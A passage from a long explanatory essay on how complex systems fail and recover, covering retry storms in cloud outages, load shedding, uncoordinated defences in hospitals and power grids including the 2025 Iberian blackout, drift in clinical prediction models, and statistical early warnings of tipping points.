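Microsoft's engineers took three hours to establish that the high load on the servers came from the loss of other servers, not a rise in traffic. As the retry calculation would predict, waiting traffic then slowed the recovery. It immediately overwhelmed the servers that came back, and they became unresponsive again, a Microsoft executive explained in Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage*.

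The outage fits the definition, though less neatly than the AWS lease problem. Email was still down the next morning, after two of the three conditions had gone. Teams had moved its traffic off the gateway early on, and the North American peak must have passed by evening. But the defect remained in the software until engineers removed it, so no one has shown that software without it would have stayed overloaded. Moving work onto other servers and the rush of waiting users both kept the failure going, but perhaps only because each server broke down so easily.

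### The air traffic ground stop of November 2026

On the afternoon of 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide because the network that carries its radio and radar data had become unstable. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports the explanation the agency gave two days later. Older equipment was receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds from two sites, in El Dorado, Arkansas, and Amarillo, Texas, and this disrupted 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft en route. The network stabilised after L3Harris, the contractor that runs it, blocked both sites. Departures resumed at 8:15 that evening, Eastern time.

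The parties involved still disagree about why the two sites flooded the network. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress on 1 December that a technician installing a router in El Dorado had carried on despite difficulties, unaware of a defect in the main fibre-optic line, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). Bedford said this sent excessive traffic through a backup copper line. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the maker of the new routers, said earlier that they "did not fail", according to The Vanguard USA's *FAA Traces Nationwide Ground Stop to New Routers* (2026). On 2 December, the transportation secretary asked for an independent investigation.

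On this evidence, the ground stop was probably an ordinary overload. The network recovered when L3Harris cut off the source of the traffic, whereas a metastable failure can continue after its source is gone. This verdict would change if the routers kept trying to connect because the older equipment was too busy to answer. Those attempts would be retries, and blocking the sites would have broken a feedback loop as well as removed a cause. The network's logs should show whether the connection rate rose as more attempts failed.

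Stopping departures was a form of load shedding. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air, and controllers landed them safely using the radios and radar that still worked. But airlines cancelled some 12,460 flights that day, not all of them because of the ground stop.

### Limiting retries

The most direct remedy for a retry storm is to allow fewer retries, but this helps less than one might expect. The example service recovers below 460 new requests a second with three retries, below 510 with two, and below 625 with one. At 800 new requests a second, even a single retry keeps it from recovering.

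Limiting retries to a share of all traffic works better. If users' programs may send at most one retry for every ten new requests, 800 new requests cause at most 880 attempts. This is below the limit of 1,000, so the service recovers as soon as the fault ends.

The budget is a disadvantage when failures have nothing to do with load. Suppose a poor connection makes one attempt in five fail at random. With three retries, only one request in about 600 is lost. Under the budget, 160 first attempts fail each second but only 80 can be retried, so 12 per cent of requests are lost. A program cannot easily tell random faults from overload, because a timeout looks the same in both cases. So many programs use retries because they are a sensible response to random faults, which are much more common than outages.

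### Waiting before trying again

Back-off means waiting before a retry, usually for longer after each failure. Adding a random delay keeps clients from all retrying at once. The one-second fault in the example leaves 800 failed requests. If all of them are retried exactly ten seconds later, the service receives 1,600 attempts in that second and becomes stuck. If the retries are spread randomly over ten seconds, they add about 80 attempts a second, which the service can handle.

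Waiting between retries spreads them out but doesn't reduce their number. The equation for L contains no delay, so if new requests keep arriving at 800 a second and each may retry three times, back-off cannot free a service that is already stuck. Recovery from a long fault is also slow. Five minutes of failure leaves 240,000 requests, and a service with spare capacity for 200 attempts a second needs at least 20 minutes to clear them. By then some users will have given up, and others will have pressed reload, which sends a new request that ignores the delay.

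### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is part of the calling program that stops sending requests when too many have failed. After a pause, it lets a few through as a test and resumes normal traffic if they succeed. If the breakers in half the users' programs stop sending requests, new requests to the example service fall to 400 a second, and the service recovers.

While the breakers are open, half of the users get no service, including many whose requests would have succeeded. The stuck service was still completing 400 requests a second, but if every breaker opens at once, it completes none for a while. Breakers that close at the same moment can also let through enough requests to restart the overload. If only one of a service's ten servers is broken, a breaker that counts failures for the whole service may cut users off from the nine that work.

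### Shedding load

Retry limits, back-off and circuit breakers all depend on the users' programs, which the operator of a service may not control. Load shedding happens in the service itself. If the example service rejects all attempts beyond 900 a second before doing any work on them, it completes 900 requests a second instead of 400. Only 800 new requests arrive each second, so the service can catch up and the retries taper off. Discarding requests whose users have already stopped waiting has a similar effect, because it removes the wasted work that sustains the overload.

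Suppose refusing a request takes 30 per cent as much work as answering one. At 2,510 attempts a second, refusals would use about 65 per cent of the service's capacity, and it would complete only about 350 requests a second, fewer than if it had refused nothing. Shedding therefore has to take little work, and ideally separate machines in front of the service do it.

Someone also has to decide whose work to refuse. During the AWS outage, engineers limited background tasks so that tasks with a user waiting for an immediate answer could go ahead. Launches of new virtual computers were working normally by 10:36, but the engineers waited until 11:23 to begin relaxing the limits on launch requests, and full recovery came at 1:50 in the afternoon. In those hours they turned some customers away to guard against a second collapse. AWS now plans to set such limits automatically from the length of the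 queue, so they should start earlier and last less time.

### Restarting slowly

A restart empties the queue, which removes the abandoned work at once, but the users are still waiting. Suppose the example service runs on ten servers that can each handle 100 attempts a second, and all of them are down. Every request then fails four times, which produces 3,200 attempts a second. The first server to come back would receive 32 times as many as it can handle, so the operator has to admit only a small share of the traffic at first or bring back many servers at the same time.

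Microsoft did both. Its engineers took blocks of servers out of service, sometimes more than half a region at a time. They had to restart each server to clear the failed state, install the corrected software, and restart it again. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* adds that they restored traffic gradually. This was slow, and the servers still out of service could not handle requests in the meantime. To avoid losing messages, Exchange Online doubled the time it would keep retrying undelivered email, from 24 to 48 hours. The retries eventually delivered the email, even though retries are very harmful in an overload.

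Microsoft has since announced that it will divide its gateway's capacity into separate parts and shrink the zones that can fail together, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). The load from a failed part should then no longer spread to all the others. This gives up some of the benefit of pooling, because a busy part can't use an idle part's capacity as freely, and Microsoft will need more spare servers to give its users the same service on an ordinary day.

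## Working at cross-purposes and holding on to outdated strategies

A program that retries a failed request acts sensibly for its own user, even when thousands of such programs together keep a service down. Woods and Branlat call the broader form of this problem working at cross-purposes. Each person, team or machine does what its role requires, but the combined effect harms the system they all belong to. This can happen with plenty of capacity to spare, as when one copy of an AWS program deleted the plan that another had just applied, or when automated systems in a cockpit counteract each other. Extra capacity also does little against a second problem Woods and Branlat describe, in which a system keeps using a strategy after the conditions that made it work have changed.

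### Crews at the same fire

Crews at a building fire divide the work. Some put water on the fire, some search for people, and some ventilate by opening windows or the roof to let out heat and smoke. Each job changes conditions for everyone else inside. In one of Woods and Branlat's cases, a crew's hose pushed heat towards another crew. In another, firefighters vented a window, which closed off an escape route because fire tends to spread towards a new opening.

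Both actions are standard and often save lives. They became dangerous because of where the other firefighters were, which the people with the hose or at the window may not have known. A reserve of fresh crews would not have prevented either problem, but a radio call beforehand might have. The call would have taken a few seconds, though, and delay can also kill people in a fire.

### Emergency departments and the wards above them

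A patient is "boarding" when the emergency department has treated and admitted them but they are still there because no ward has taken them. In *Colliding Dilemmas*, Stephens, Woods and colleagues trace much of this to wards protecting their own capacity for manoeuvre. In one hospital, the intensive care unit delayed or refused patients until the emergency department had completed laboratory tests or intensive treatments. The unit may have been responding to a rule requiring one nurse for every patient. It was behaving responsibly by its own standards, but critically ill patients tend to do worse when they are transferred late. In many hospitals, intensive care has authority over these patients while the emergency department is responsible for them, so intensive care does not have to deal with the effects of the delays it causes.

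Such defences provoke other defences. One emergency department began moving admitted patients into the corridors of the wards without asking the wards first. Other departments go "on diversion", meaning they refuse ambulances and the patients go to neighbouring hospitals, though some regions forbid this.

Passing work along leaves the hospital's total reserve unchanged, but hoarding beds reduces it. Suppose each of four wards has a one-in-ten chance of needing an extra bed on any day, and each secretly holds one back, taking four beds out of use. Two shared beds would be enough except when three or more wards needed one on the same day, which would happen about once in 270 days. The other two beds could go to boarding patients.

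A department can also try to solve the problem alone. When budget cuts led psychiatric wards to delay admissions, one emergency department set up an area where a single nurse could watch up to six psychiatric patients. But it also relaxed its standards for discharging mental health patients at weekends, when insurance rules made admission difficult, which presumably moved some of the risk to the patients. At another hospital, the emergency department and the wards cooperated. The emergency department gave up one of its five treatment areas for boarding patients, and the wards agreed to provide the nurses. The emergency staff could then concentrate on new arrivals, and the wards were under less pressure to find beds immediately. Stephens and colleagues give no figures on how patients fared, so this model is plausible but unproven.

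### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all grid electricity. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the outage affected more than 50 million people, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. A panel of 49 experts published its final report in March 2026. According to *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a summary by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, experts from two unaffected operators led the panel. Its members also included people from Spain's grid operator and regulator, whose decisions and rules it had to examine.

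The grid failed because its voltage was too high. In any alternating-current grid, some power moves back and forth between the network and the equipment on it without doing useful work. Engineers call this reactive power and measure it in megavars. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and supplying it raises the voltage. Long lines carrying little current supply reactive power, so voltage tends to rise when the grid is lightly loaded.

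Many of Spain's solar and wind plants were absorbing reactive power that day, which helped to hold the voltage down. Each plant has relays, automatic switches that disconnect it when the voltage is high enough to threaten its equipment. Disconnecting protects the plant but stops it from absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises for its neighbours.

Suppose ten plants each absorb 100 megavars, and losing one plant raises the grid's voltage by 2 kilovolts. Their relays are set to disconnect them at voltages 1 kilovolt apart, from 436 to 445 kilovolts. If the voltage reaches 436, one plant disconnects and the voltage rises to 438. Two more then disconnect, which raises it to 442, and another four raise it to 450, above every remaining setting. If all ten had stayed connected, the voltage would have stopped at 436. If the settings were 3 kilovolts apart, the first disconnection would raise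 the voltage to 438, but the next relay would not act until 439, so the cascade would end there. Yet no owner gains by raising their own setting alone, because a plant that stayed connected while the other nine disconnected would face 454 kilovolts and might lose its transformer.

The table combines times from Power Magazine's account with times from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the slides the panel used to present its findings.

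| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Power and voltage oscillate in two episodes; operators cut exports and reconnect lines |
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 megawatts |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 megawatts |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | 928 megawatts disconnect in five provinces |
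| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France goes, and the system collapses |

The disconnections did a lot of harm. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025), revised after the panel reported, estimates that the 500-megawatt reduction before the first large trip removed about 100 megavars of absorption over 48 seconds. That trip, near Granada, then removed 165 megavars at once. The next big loss came 19 seconds later, and another followed within about a second.

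Some of these disconnections should not have happened. The panel found relays with thresholds below the required level and others that acted instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Digital Substation, a trade publication, counts at least ten trips that broke the applicable requirements. Just before the Granada trip, the 400-kilovolt grid was at 417.9 kilovolts, below even the 420-kilovolt limit used elsewhere in Europe. Relays often measure the voltage inside a plant or on the far side of a transformer, where it can be too high even when the grid voltage is acceptable. For some disconnections, voltage data from the point where the plant joins the grid are unavailable, so it is hard to judge whether the relay acted too early.

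But the danger would have remained even with correct settings. Spanish rules allowed the 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. A plant could therefore follow every rule and still disconnect at a voltage the grid was allowed to reach.

The voltage had also been rising for almost a minute before the first large trip, and relays at large plants had little to do with this. Most renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in proportion to their output and did not respond to the voltage. When they reduced their output, they absorbed less reactive power. Several large conventional plants delivered the required reactive power less than 75 per cent of the time, and the rules imposed no financial penalty for this. Small rooftop solar systems were also disconnecting, and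 the grid operators could neither see nor control them.

The operators could absorb reactive power with shunt reactors, but had to switch them by hand. At 12:32, about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some of the rest minutes earlier because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations. The panel concluded that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds.

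The operators' response to the oscillations was an example of working at cross-purposes. Cutting exports and reconnecting lines damped the oscillations, as intended, but also left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, notes that these were standard actions operators had agreed in advance.

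The disconnections therefore turned an existing voltage problem into a blackout. The panel's simulations suggest that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the resistance to changes in frequency that heavy spinning generators provide, would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe. Only equipment that responds automatically could have supplied the extra reactive power in time. *The Race between Protection and Control* (2026) therefore proposes a method for working out how much of this fast reserve a grid needs, where it should be and how quickly it must respond.

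### Strategies that outlast their conditions

The emergency plans in both countries worked as designed, automatically disconnecting customers when the grid's frequency fell. This is the right response to a shortage of generation, the main problem the planners had in mind. But the blackout began with excessive voltage, and disconnecting customers can raise the voltage further. Albustami and Taha list the loss of load among the factors that raised it in the final minute.

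This is an example of what Woods and Branlat call being stuck in outdated behaviours. Sometimes people know a strategy is out of date but cannot replace it. The Spanish rule that allowed 435 kilovolts dated from 1998, according to Digital Substation. UKERC reports that before the blackout, Spain's grid operator had identified the lack of voltage control by renewable plants as a weakness and was waiting for the regulator to approve new requirements.

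Changes can also happen within minutes. Woods and Branlat describe a fire crew that opened a door, wrongly assuming that water was ready. Opening a door gives a fire more air, so crews want water in the hose first. Experienced crews probably make this assumption because it is usually correct and checking it every time would slow them down.

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia was a slower case. During its launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and damaged the left wing. Foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights and they had returned safely, so NASA had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance issue between flights. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers cancelled the requests. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing during re-entry, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

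Columbia fits the definition less well than the emergency plans do, because it is not clear that conditions had changed. Foam could probably have destroyed an earlier shuttle if it had hit a vulnerable spot, and NASA may have been lucky. To prevent such failures, an organisation whose strategy once worked needs to watch for changes in its surroundings, while one that has been lucky needs to re-examine why it thought the strategy was safe, even if nothing has changed.

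### Sepsis alerts in early 2020

A prediction model can have the same problem. It applies what it learned from past cases to new ones, and unless someone updates it, it keeps doing so however much the world changes. It can then work exactly as its developers intended and still give wrong answers.

The first wave of COVID-19 was a sudden change of this kind. Many American hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At the University of Michigan, nurses complained of too many alerts, and in April 2020 the hospital paused them.

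Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked whether alerts had increased. They collected the model's scores at 24 hospitals in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020, and aligned them by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case. They counted at most one alert per patient per day. Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after, the number of patients fell by 35 per cent, from 10,159 to 6,634, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations. Yet daily alerts rose by 43 per cent, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9 to 21 per cent.

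The cancellations explain only part of this. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be about 14 per cent. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker or different.

Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so the study does not show that the extra alerts were wrong. More than a quarter of hospital patients in the first wave went to intensive care or died, and a warning about such a patient may well have been correct. But hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts mainly for bacterial infections, so even an accurate alert could lead staff to follow an unsuitable procedure. The extra alerts also took time from nurses who had little to spare.

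### How newer models have held up

More recent studies do measure accuracy. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, examined a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to find patients at high risk of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. They used the original 2016 version to recalculate scores for more than five million veterans in each year from 2016 to 2020.

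There was no significant change between 2016 and 2018, but over the whole period the share of flagged patients who went into hospital or died fell from 18.3 to 14.3 per cent. These outcomes also became about a fifth less common, falling from 3.8 to 3.0 per cent of all the veterans. The model always flags the riskiest tenth of patients, so when fewer people go into hospital or die, more of its warnings are false alarms. This can happen even if the model has not gone out of date. In both 2016 and 2020, it flagged about 48 per cent of the patients who had these outcomes. Its ranking of patients had hardly deteriorated, though its estimates of risk had become unreliable for the patients at highest risk.

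The false alarms also affected a measure of the quality of care. Veterans Affairs offices track the share of high-risk patients who have a palliative care visit, which focuses on comfort and quality of life. That share barely changed, from 2.9 per cent in 2018 to 2.8 per cent in 2020. But among the high-risk patients who had a visit, the proportion who were false alarms rose from 61 to 69 per cent, a change that managers would have missed if they looked only at the overall figure.

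Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems for 18 to 24 months after a large healthcare organisation began using them. Nobody retrained the systems or changed their alert thresholds in that time. The table compares their performance in testing with their performance from the seventh month of use onwards. The ranking score measures how well a system orders patients by risk, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect order, on the same scale as the tests for bleeding. The calibration slope measures whether the predicted risks are spread out by the right amount, with 1 being ideal and a lower slope meaning that the predictions are too extreme.

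| System's task | Ranking score, testing | Ranking score, later use | Calibration slope, testing | Calibration slope, later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict deterioration | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Predict sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Support diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Predict outcomes from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

With a slope of 0.71, if the model gives one patient 16 times another's odds of deteriorating, the true ratio is only about 7. The model may still rank the two patients correctly, but a hospital that calls for help when predicted risk passes a fixed level will do so for the wrong number of patients. In the deterioration and sepsis systems, the slope fell in the first six months while the ranking score dropped by only 0.01, so a hospital that monitored only the ranking score would have noticed the problem late.

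The decline in calibration was more closely associated with missing and late data than with changes in the patients. For example, a laboratory result might not be ready when the model needed it. If this association is causal, a hospital can make its model outdated by changing how staff record their work. The study has a single author, covers one organisation, and does not name the systems, so it gives reason to check for this problem elsewhere but cannot show how common it is.

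Older versions of a model held up better in a study of public hospitals in Hong Kong. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* trained a model separately on each year's patients from 2008 to 2017 and tested every version on patients from 2018. The version trained on 2008 data had a ranking score of 0.852 for predicting deaths, and the one trained on 2017 data had 0.878. That difference of 0.026 is smaller than the drop in three of Kopanitsa's four systems within two years of use.

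One likely reason for the difference is that the Hong Kong test was retrospective. Staff had time to complete the records, whereas Kopanitsa's systems had to use whatever was available when they made each prediction. The Hong Kong test also ended before the pandemic, and a ranking score would not reveal poor calibration. These studies suggest that prediction models deteriorate slowly in ordinary years, and that sudden shocks and changes in a hospital's own routines are more dangerous. Monitoring could catch both, and experts widely recommend it, but *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, found that practical standards for what to measure and when to act are still incomplete.

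### Whose goals, and over what period

Woods and Branlat call working at cross-purposes and holding on to outdated behaviours maladaptive. Critics can fairly object that this label depends on whose goals count and over what period, and that it is easy to apply once things have gone wrong.

The Iberian blackout illustrates the difficulty. The disconnections were disastrous for the grid over the next half-minute, but they protected plant owners' expensive equipment. Over the whole day, they may even have helped the public. Portugal's grid was fully back soon after midnight and Spain's transmission grid by about four in the morning, and recovery would probably have taken much longer if the high voltage had wrecked many plants' transformers. Similarly, Stephens and colleagues class the emergency department's decision to move patients into ward corridors as a defensive strategy, which they expect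 not to benefit the wider system, but they also cite a study in which patients moved this way fared no worse. They accept that some defensive strategies may be better overall.

Woods and Branlat reply that anyone who calls a behaviour maladaptive has to say from which perspective. For example, "the relay settings were maladaptive" is too vague to test, but engineers can use a simulation to check whether the settings made it harder to keep the grid running through a rise in voltage. This answers the charge of vagueness, but it does not settle whose perspective should prevail. Someone still has to decide how much risk to their equipment plant owners should accept for the sake of everyone else's electricity supply, because no theory of adaptive systems can determine that.

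Stating the perspective does not remove hindsight either. The label is fairer when people had evidence of the problem beforehand. In Spain, the grid operator had already asked for different rules, and NASA's engineers had asked for pictures. But even in Spain the evidence was mixed, since the operators had calculated that morning that the grid could survive the loss of any single component. The label is least fair to the fire crew at the door. If crews usually find that the water is ready, and opening the door promptly saves lives, then assuming the water is ready may be a good practice that failed on this occasion.

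The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected a great deal of evidence that units can avoid working at cross-purposes even when each is right by its own standards. She studied communities that had shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation water for generations without ruining them. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a rule dating from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the common pasture as they could feed through the winter. Successful groups tended to make their own rules, check that members followed them and punish violations, mildly at first. Ostrom also found that people playing laboratory games took less from a shared pool when they could talk to one another.

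The shared boarding area is an arrangement of this kind, because both sides contributed to it and could use it. Spain's grid lacked some of the conditions Ostrom identified. The ability to absorb reactive power was in effect a shared resource, but conventional plants that contributed too little faced no penalty, and nobody had made sure every relay was set correctly. The panel recommends checking relay settings and giving regulators a more active role in enforcing the rules, including through financial incentives. Stephens and colleagues warn that monitoring from above can encourage units to game the figures, a real risk in a hospital where staff can say a free bed is still being cleaned.

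Ostrom's communities were also mostly small and stable, and they had whole seasons to notice overuse and argue about it. The Iberian grid collapsed about half a minute after the first large trip, which left its members no time to talk. They would have had to agree beforehand and build that agreement into the settings of their relays and voltage controls. Those settings would then need regular review, or they could become outdated too.

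## Whether an approaching collapse can be detected

Safety calculations like the one Spain's grid operators made on the morning of the blackout cover only the events that somebody has thought to list. Engineers and scientists also try to detect an approaching collapse from the system's own behaviour. One approach is to measure how hard the system is working and compare this with its limit, as the compensatory reserve does for a bleeding patient. The other is to look for statistical signs that the system is recovering more slowly from the constant small disturbances it faces.

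Measuring effort requires observing a correction and knowing or estimating its limit. Both are possible for an autopilot but not for a lake, because nobody can list everything that keeps the lake's water clear, let alone estimate how much more each process could do. The statistical approach appeals to people who study lakes, fish stocks and the climate because it needs only a long record of one quantity, but it requires stronger assumptions about how the system will fail.

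### Why recovery slows near a tipping point

A tipping point is a threshold at which a small change in conditions makes a system shift abruptly to a different state. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) explained in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* why very different systems should behave alike as they approach a tipping point.

A fish population may have a healthy size, to which it returns after a bad year, and a smaller critical size, below which it dies out. As fishing increases, the healthy size falls and the critical size rises. The closer the two sizes get, the more slowly the population recovers from small losses. Researchers call this critical slowing down. In one simple model, the speed of recovery is proportional to the gap between the two sizes, so halving the gap doubles the recovery time. When the two sizes meet, the population no longer recovers.

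Nobody needs to push the fish stock to measure this, because weather and chance do so constantly. A simple equation for the result is

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise,

where x is the distance from the healthy size and a is the share of a displacement that remains one time step later. If the fluctuations have settled to a constant variance V, and the noise has variance σ², then V = a²V + σ², which gives

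V = σ²/(1 − a²).

| Share remaining after one step (a) | Steps to lose half of a displacement | Displacement left after ten steps | Variance, as a multiple of the noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1% | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 35% | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 90% | 50 |

Schweitzer (2026) points out in *Resilience* that slow recovery is itself dangerous, because a second shock may arrive before the system has recovered from the first. If a large shock arrives every ten steps, a system with a = 0.5 has almost fully recovered before the next one, while a system with a = 0.99 still retains most of the previous shock's effect.

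An analyst can look for rising variance and rising autocorrelation in the record. Autocorrelation is the correlation between each reading and the next, and in this equation it equals a. Either sign can mislead on its own. If swings in the weather double in size, the variance of the fish population quadruples with no change in a. Disturbances that last for several steps, such as a long cold spell, raise the autocorrelation even when the population recovers as fast as before.

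The analyst also needs a lot of data. By the usual formula for the uncertainty of such estimates, distinguishing an a of 0.5 from one of 0.6 takes about 560 readings before the change and 560 after it, or about three years of daily readings.

### Tests in yeast and in a lake

*Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (Dai, Vorselen and colleagues, 2012) tested the theory on baker's yeast. Yeast cells break down table sugar outside their walls, so each cell can feed on sugar its neighbours have broken down, and a sparse population grows more slowly than a moderately dense one. Every day, the researchers moved a small fraction of each population to fresh food. At a dilution factor of 750, they moved one part in 750, so the yeast had to multiply 750-fold in a day to maintain its numbers.

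The researchers started populations at many different densities to find the stable density and the critical density at each of several dilution factors. Between factors of about 500 and 1,600, a population settled at the stable density if it started above the critical density and died out if it started below. At higher factors, every population died out. The researchers then kept settled populations in very salty water for one day. Those at low dilution factors recovered, but those at higher ones went extinct, even though they had also been stable until then.

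To look for warning signs, Dai and colleagues followed at least 46 identical populations at each dilution factor for five days. Fluctuations in density, relative to the average, began to grow substantially at a dilution factor of around 1,000 and eventually more than quadrupled. The autocorrelation time, which measures how long a fluctuation persists, rose from less than two days to more than a week. A third proposed sign, increasing lopsidedness in the fluctuations, did not appear.

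This is strong evidence that critical slowing down happens in a living system, because the researchers knew where the tipping point was and had not selected populations because they had collapsed. It is weaker evidence that a manager could use the effect. A fishery has one stock instead of 46, and conditions change while someone measures it. *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, another yeast study, found that the signal became harder to separate from the noise closer to the tipping point, and the researchers had to observe the population for longer.

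A whole-lake experiment came closer to practical use. Michael Pace and colleagues gradually added nutrients to a lake to provoke a bloom of algae, and monitored an untreated lake nearby. They stopped adding nutrients when readings passed warning limits they had set beforehand, and the algae soon declined to roughly the level of the untreated lake. A third lake, where they kept adding nutrients, had a large bloom. According to the University of Virginia, the warning came more than two weeks before the bloom. *Time scale of resilience loss* analysed frequent readings from a fertilisation experiment of this kind and found that autocorrelation rose sharply in the fertilised lake compared with the untreated one, at both fine and coarse time steps.

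Acting on a warning in real time is a much harder test than finding one in old data. Still, only one lake received the treatment, and the researchers knew they were fertilising it. Simply stopping after a set amount of nutrient might have worked as well. The researchers could also account for the weather by comparing the lake with an untreated one, which few managers have.

### Records that ended in collapse

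Most of the other evidence is retrospective. Scheffer and colleagues cite a study that found rising autocorrelation before all eight of the abrupt climate changes it examined, and another in which the variance of a patient's brain signals rose minutes before an epileptic seizure. Dai and colleagues mention similar signs before the cascading failure of the western North American power grid in 1996. Researchers chose each of these records because it ended in a sudden change.

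The title of *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) refers to a Californian trial in which a mathematics instructor testified that a random person had less than one chance in 12 million of matching the description of the culprit. The trial ended in a conviction, which the state's supreme court reversed in 1968. Because several people among millions may match, the chance that a matching person is innocent can be much higher than the chance that an innocent person matches.

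Boettiger and Hastings simulated animal populations under constant conditions, so nothing was pushing them towards a tipping point. In 266 of the simulations, the population still died out through a chance series of deaths. The researchers then examined the 500 readings before each collapse, as someone studying a historical disaster would. Rising variance and autocorrelation were more common in these records than in the simulations as a whole. To cross the critical size by chance, a population has to take many steps in the same direction quickly, which looks like large, persistent fluctuations.

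Boettiger and Hastings argue that the later collapse of these populations does not make the warning correct, because at the moment of the forecast a population on such an excursion is still likely to return to its normal size. In their follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), they add that any unusually large excursion raises the variance, including the many that end without a collapse.

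Experiments with replicates, like the yeast study, avoid this bias. Fitting a specific model of an approaching tipping point to the data, instead of looking for any upward trend, also largely avoids it, though Boettiger and Hastings do not consider that method immune. It detected no approaching tipping point in any of the 266 records.

### Collapses that do not pass through a tipping point

Scheffer and colleagues accepted from the start that the warning signs would be missing if a rare shock or a rapid change in conditions caused the collapse. Icy roads seem to be an example. Yi and Seo (2026), in *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions*, examined 2,427 occasions on which ice began to form at 121 South Korean road weather stations, which record conditions every minute. Signs of slowing recovery did not consistently appear before the ice, probably because the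 weather moves the road surface into freezing conditions without the road gradually becoming less stable beforehand. Recent changes in the weather and conditions in the surrounding area were more useful for forecasting ice. Adding the surrounding weather to forecasts made three and six hours ahead cut false alarms by 62 to 67 per cent.

The warning signs can also appear when no collapse is coming. Kéfi et al. (2013) asked whether variance and autocorrelation also rise before gradual changes, which would mean they are not specific to catastrophes. Scheffer and colleagues acknowledged that slower recovery from disturbances does occur near milder thresholds. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) reports that in systems with many interacting parts, the signs may emerge only very close to the tipping point, which leaves little time to act.

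### Controllers that smooth away the evidence

Automation presents a further difficulty, because a good controller suppresses the very fluctuations that an analyst would study. The earlier equation for a process that runs away without correction, dx/dt = ax + d − u, makes this precise. Let a be 1 and the maximum correction be 10, and suppose the controller sets the correction u to the steady disturbance d plus three times the displacement x. Then

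dx/dt = x + d − (d + 3x) = −2x.

The speed at which the system recovers from a small displacement does not depend on the disturbance, d. The displacement halves in about 0.35 time units whether d is 2 or 9. But as d rises from 2 to 9, the largest knock from which the system can recover shrinks from 8 to 1. When d passes 10 the system collapses, with no earlier change in its small fluctuations.

*Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026) argues that the speed of recovery and the chance of escaping from the normal state are different questions that need different indicators. In the controlled process, the speed of recovery from small knocks does not indicate the chance of escape at all. Larger knocks would reveal the problem. With d at 9, a displacement of 0.5 drives the correction to its limit, so the process begins to recover at half the usual speed. But a knock larger than 1 will cause the collapse,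 so it is much safer for an engineer to read the correction.

Honeybees are controllers of this kind, since they keep the hive near 35 °C in summer. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) used temperature readings taken every 20 minutes from ten hives in northern Italy. Five colonies were heavily infested with parasitic mites and eventually collapsed, while the other five were treated and survived.

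Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the colonies that later collapsed, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in many of the colonies that survived. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, variance scored 0.32 with daily averages and 0.53 with the full data, while autocorrelation scored 0.48 and 0.38. The best sign was a fall in average temperature, which scored 0.57 and 0.66. Ten hives are too few for precise scores, but these results don't support a hive alarm based on slowing recovery.

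In some hives, the temperature stayed steady for weeks while the number of bees fell. The bees heat the hive, so counting them would come closer to measuring its reserve, but a trained observer would have to inspect the combs at night. Short records were also a problem. When Proverbio and colleagues simulated a colony whose death rate slowly rises, they found no lasting signal in a year of data, however often they sampled it. A clear signal required about 1,600 days of data, far longer than a beekeeper can wait.

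### How many alarms would be false

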